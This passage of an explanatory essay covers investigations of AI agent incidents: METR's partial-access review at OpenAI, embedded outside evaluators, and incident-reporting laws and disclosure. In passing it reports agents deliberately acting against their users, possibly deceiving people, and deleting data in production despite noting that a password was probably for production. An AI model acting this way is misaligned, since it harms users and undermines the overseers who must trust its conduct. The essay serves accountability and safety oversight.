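The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies track such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones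 could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR's own investigation at OpenAI met only part of this standard.

| What METR's proposal calls for | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | It could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents. |
| Complete transcripts or working copies of the environment | It had about 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. |
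| Interviews with staff | It spoke with nine researchers in some depth. |
| Searches of the training data | How the behavior arose in training was out of scope. |
| A judgment on the developer's planned remedies | This was out of scope. |

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR's team couldn't test whether the model would behave the same way again.

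### Redactions and paraphrases

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction, and the report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Such a statement helps because readers who see a redaction know that something was withheld. Silence is hard to interpret when, as in Dye's model of company managers, the audience doesn't know whether there was anything to report. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment of what was important, but METR had read the missing material and didn't work for OpenAI.

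METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. The brackets show readers which passages are paraphrased, but a paraphrase is already an interpretation, and readers may need an agent's exact words to decide whether it meant to deceive somebody.

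OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and in response METR made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", which are largely matters of framing. METR says it knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. If METR had published the comments and the changes, readers could have judged whether the report had become milder.

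### Outside evaluators with longer access

Since then, two developers have given outsiders more regular access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace in its offices, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

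A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each one's access depends on what its assessment needs. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.

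Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has published some of the most detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may describe the conditions and limits of their work in public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules on publication:

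- OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.
- Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.
- Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

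The right to report a refusal is valuable because it stops the company from secretly withholding confirmation. The rule about employees is more worrying, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a log is missing. Apollo couldn't publish that without OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, and the missing log might have provided that evidence.

Critics also think the program offers less access than OpenAI promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, and that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's pledge.

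Broad access matters because evaluators can only request records they know exist. If they can search a company's systems, they might find a second message board or an unreported incident. An evaluator who receives selected files depends on whoever selected them, as METR did with its first 285 transcripts, though it found no sign that OpenAI had chosen them to mislead. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates support it.

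### What the rules require

These arrangements are voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI. California passed its own law, SB 53, in September 2025.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
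| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| California's SB 524 | Police departments in the state | Keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as the official report |

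The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The reporting deadline shortens to ten days for a death and two days for the most serious disruptions. The Act's duties take effect in stages, and those for high-risk systems are among the last. SB 53 covers a narrower set of events, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The deletion in the ten-line log would probably fall outside both laws.

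Neither law does much to ensure that investigators can check a report against the underlying record. Under SB 53, a report must include the date, a short description of the event, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but the developer doesn't have to attach the transcripts. A developer that redacts a safety document it is required to publish must keep the unredacted information for five years, but this rule doesn't cover agents' logs in general.

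The EU Act goes further for high-risk systems, requiring companies to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That would have been long enough for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic detected after about two months, but it might be too short for harm that surfaces a year later. After a serious incident, the provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in ways that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

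SB 524 is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI-drafted reports. Besides keeping the draft, a department has to disclose the use of AI, have the officer sign the report, and record who used the tool and which video or audio it drew on. A defense lawyer who obtains the draft can compare it with the signed version and see what the officer changed. If nothing changed, the lawyer has a reason to ask whether the officer checked the draft, though the match doesn't prove that the officer failed to. Companies could easily adopt the same rule for postmortems.

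The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA on notifying the government and sharing information is only advice.

### How much should companies disclose?

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Logs can also contain private information about people who had nothing to do with the incident. Publishing the complete evidence behind the ten-line log might expose a working password and the records of 312 customers.

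Disclosure can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and concluded that learning from incidents and punishing those responsible often require opposite designs. People may not volunteer a mistake to an agency that can fine them for it. They suggest that governments could run a separate system for each purpose. The US aviation regulator, for instance, has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of workers.

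One argument for disclosure is that the company controlling the log often has the most to lose from its release. If the company alone decides what is sensitive, it can withhold embarrassing entries as well as dangerous ones. Other companies may also need technical details to prevent a similar incident, and people who were harmed may need evidence to seek compensation. Confidential review doesn't fully meet these needs, because outsiders have to accept the reviewer's word.

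A reasonable compromise is to let an independent reviewer read everything and say publicly whether the redactions matter. For example, Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) discusses both the evidence and the redactions in the public version. The arrangement works only if the reviewer is free to criticize the redactions and the company keeps the original.

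The company could remove the password and the customers' names from the ten-line log without weakening any finding. If it also wanted to remove the agent's note in line 4, perhaps to protect the agent's reasoning as a trade secret, the reviewer should insist on at least one sentence in its place: "Before the deletion, the agent wrote that the password was probably for production."
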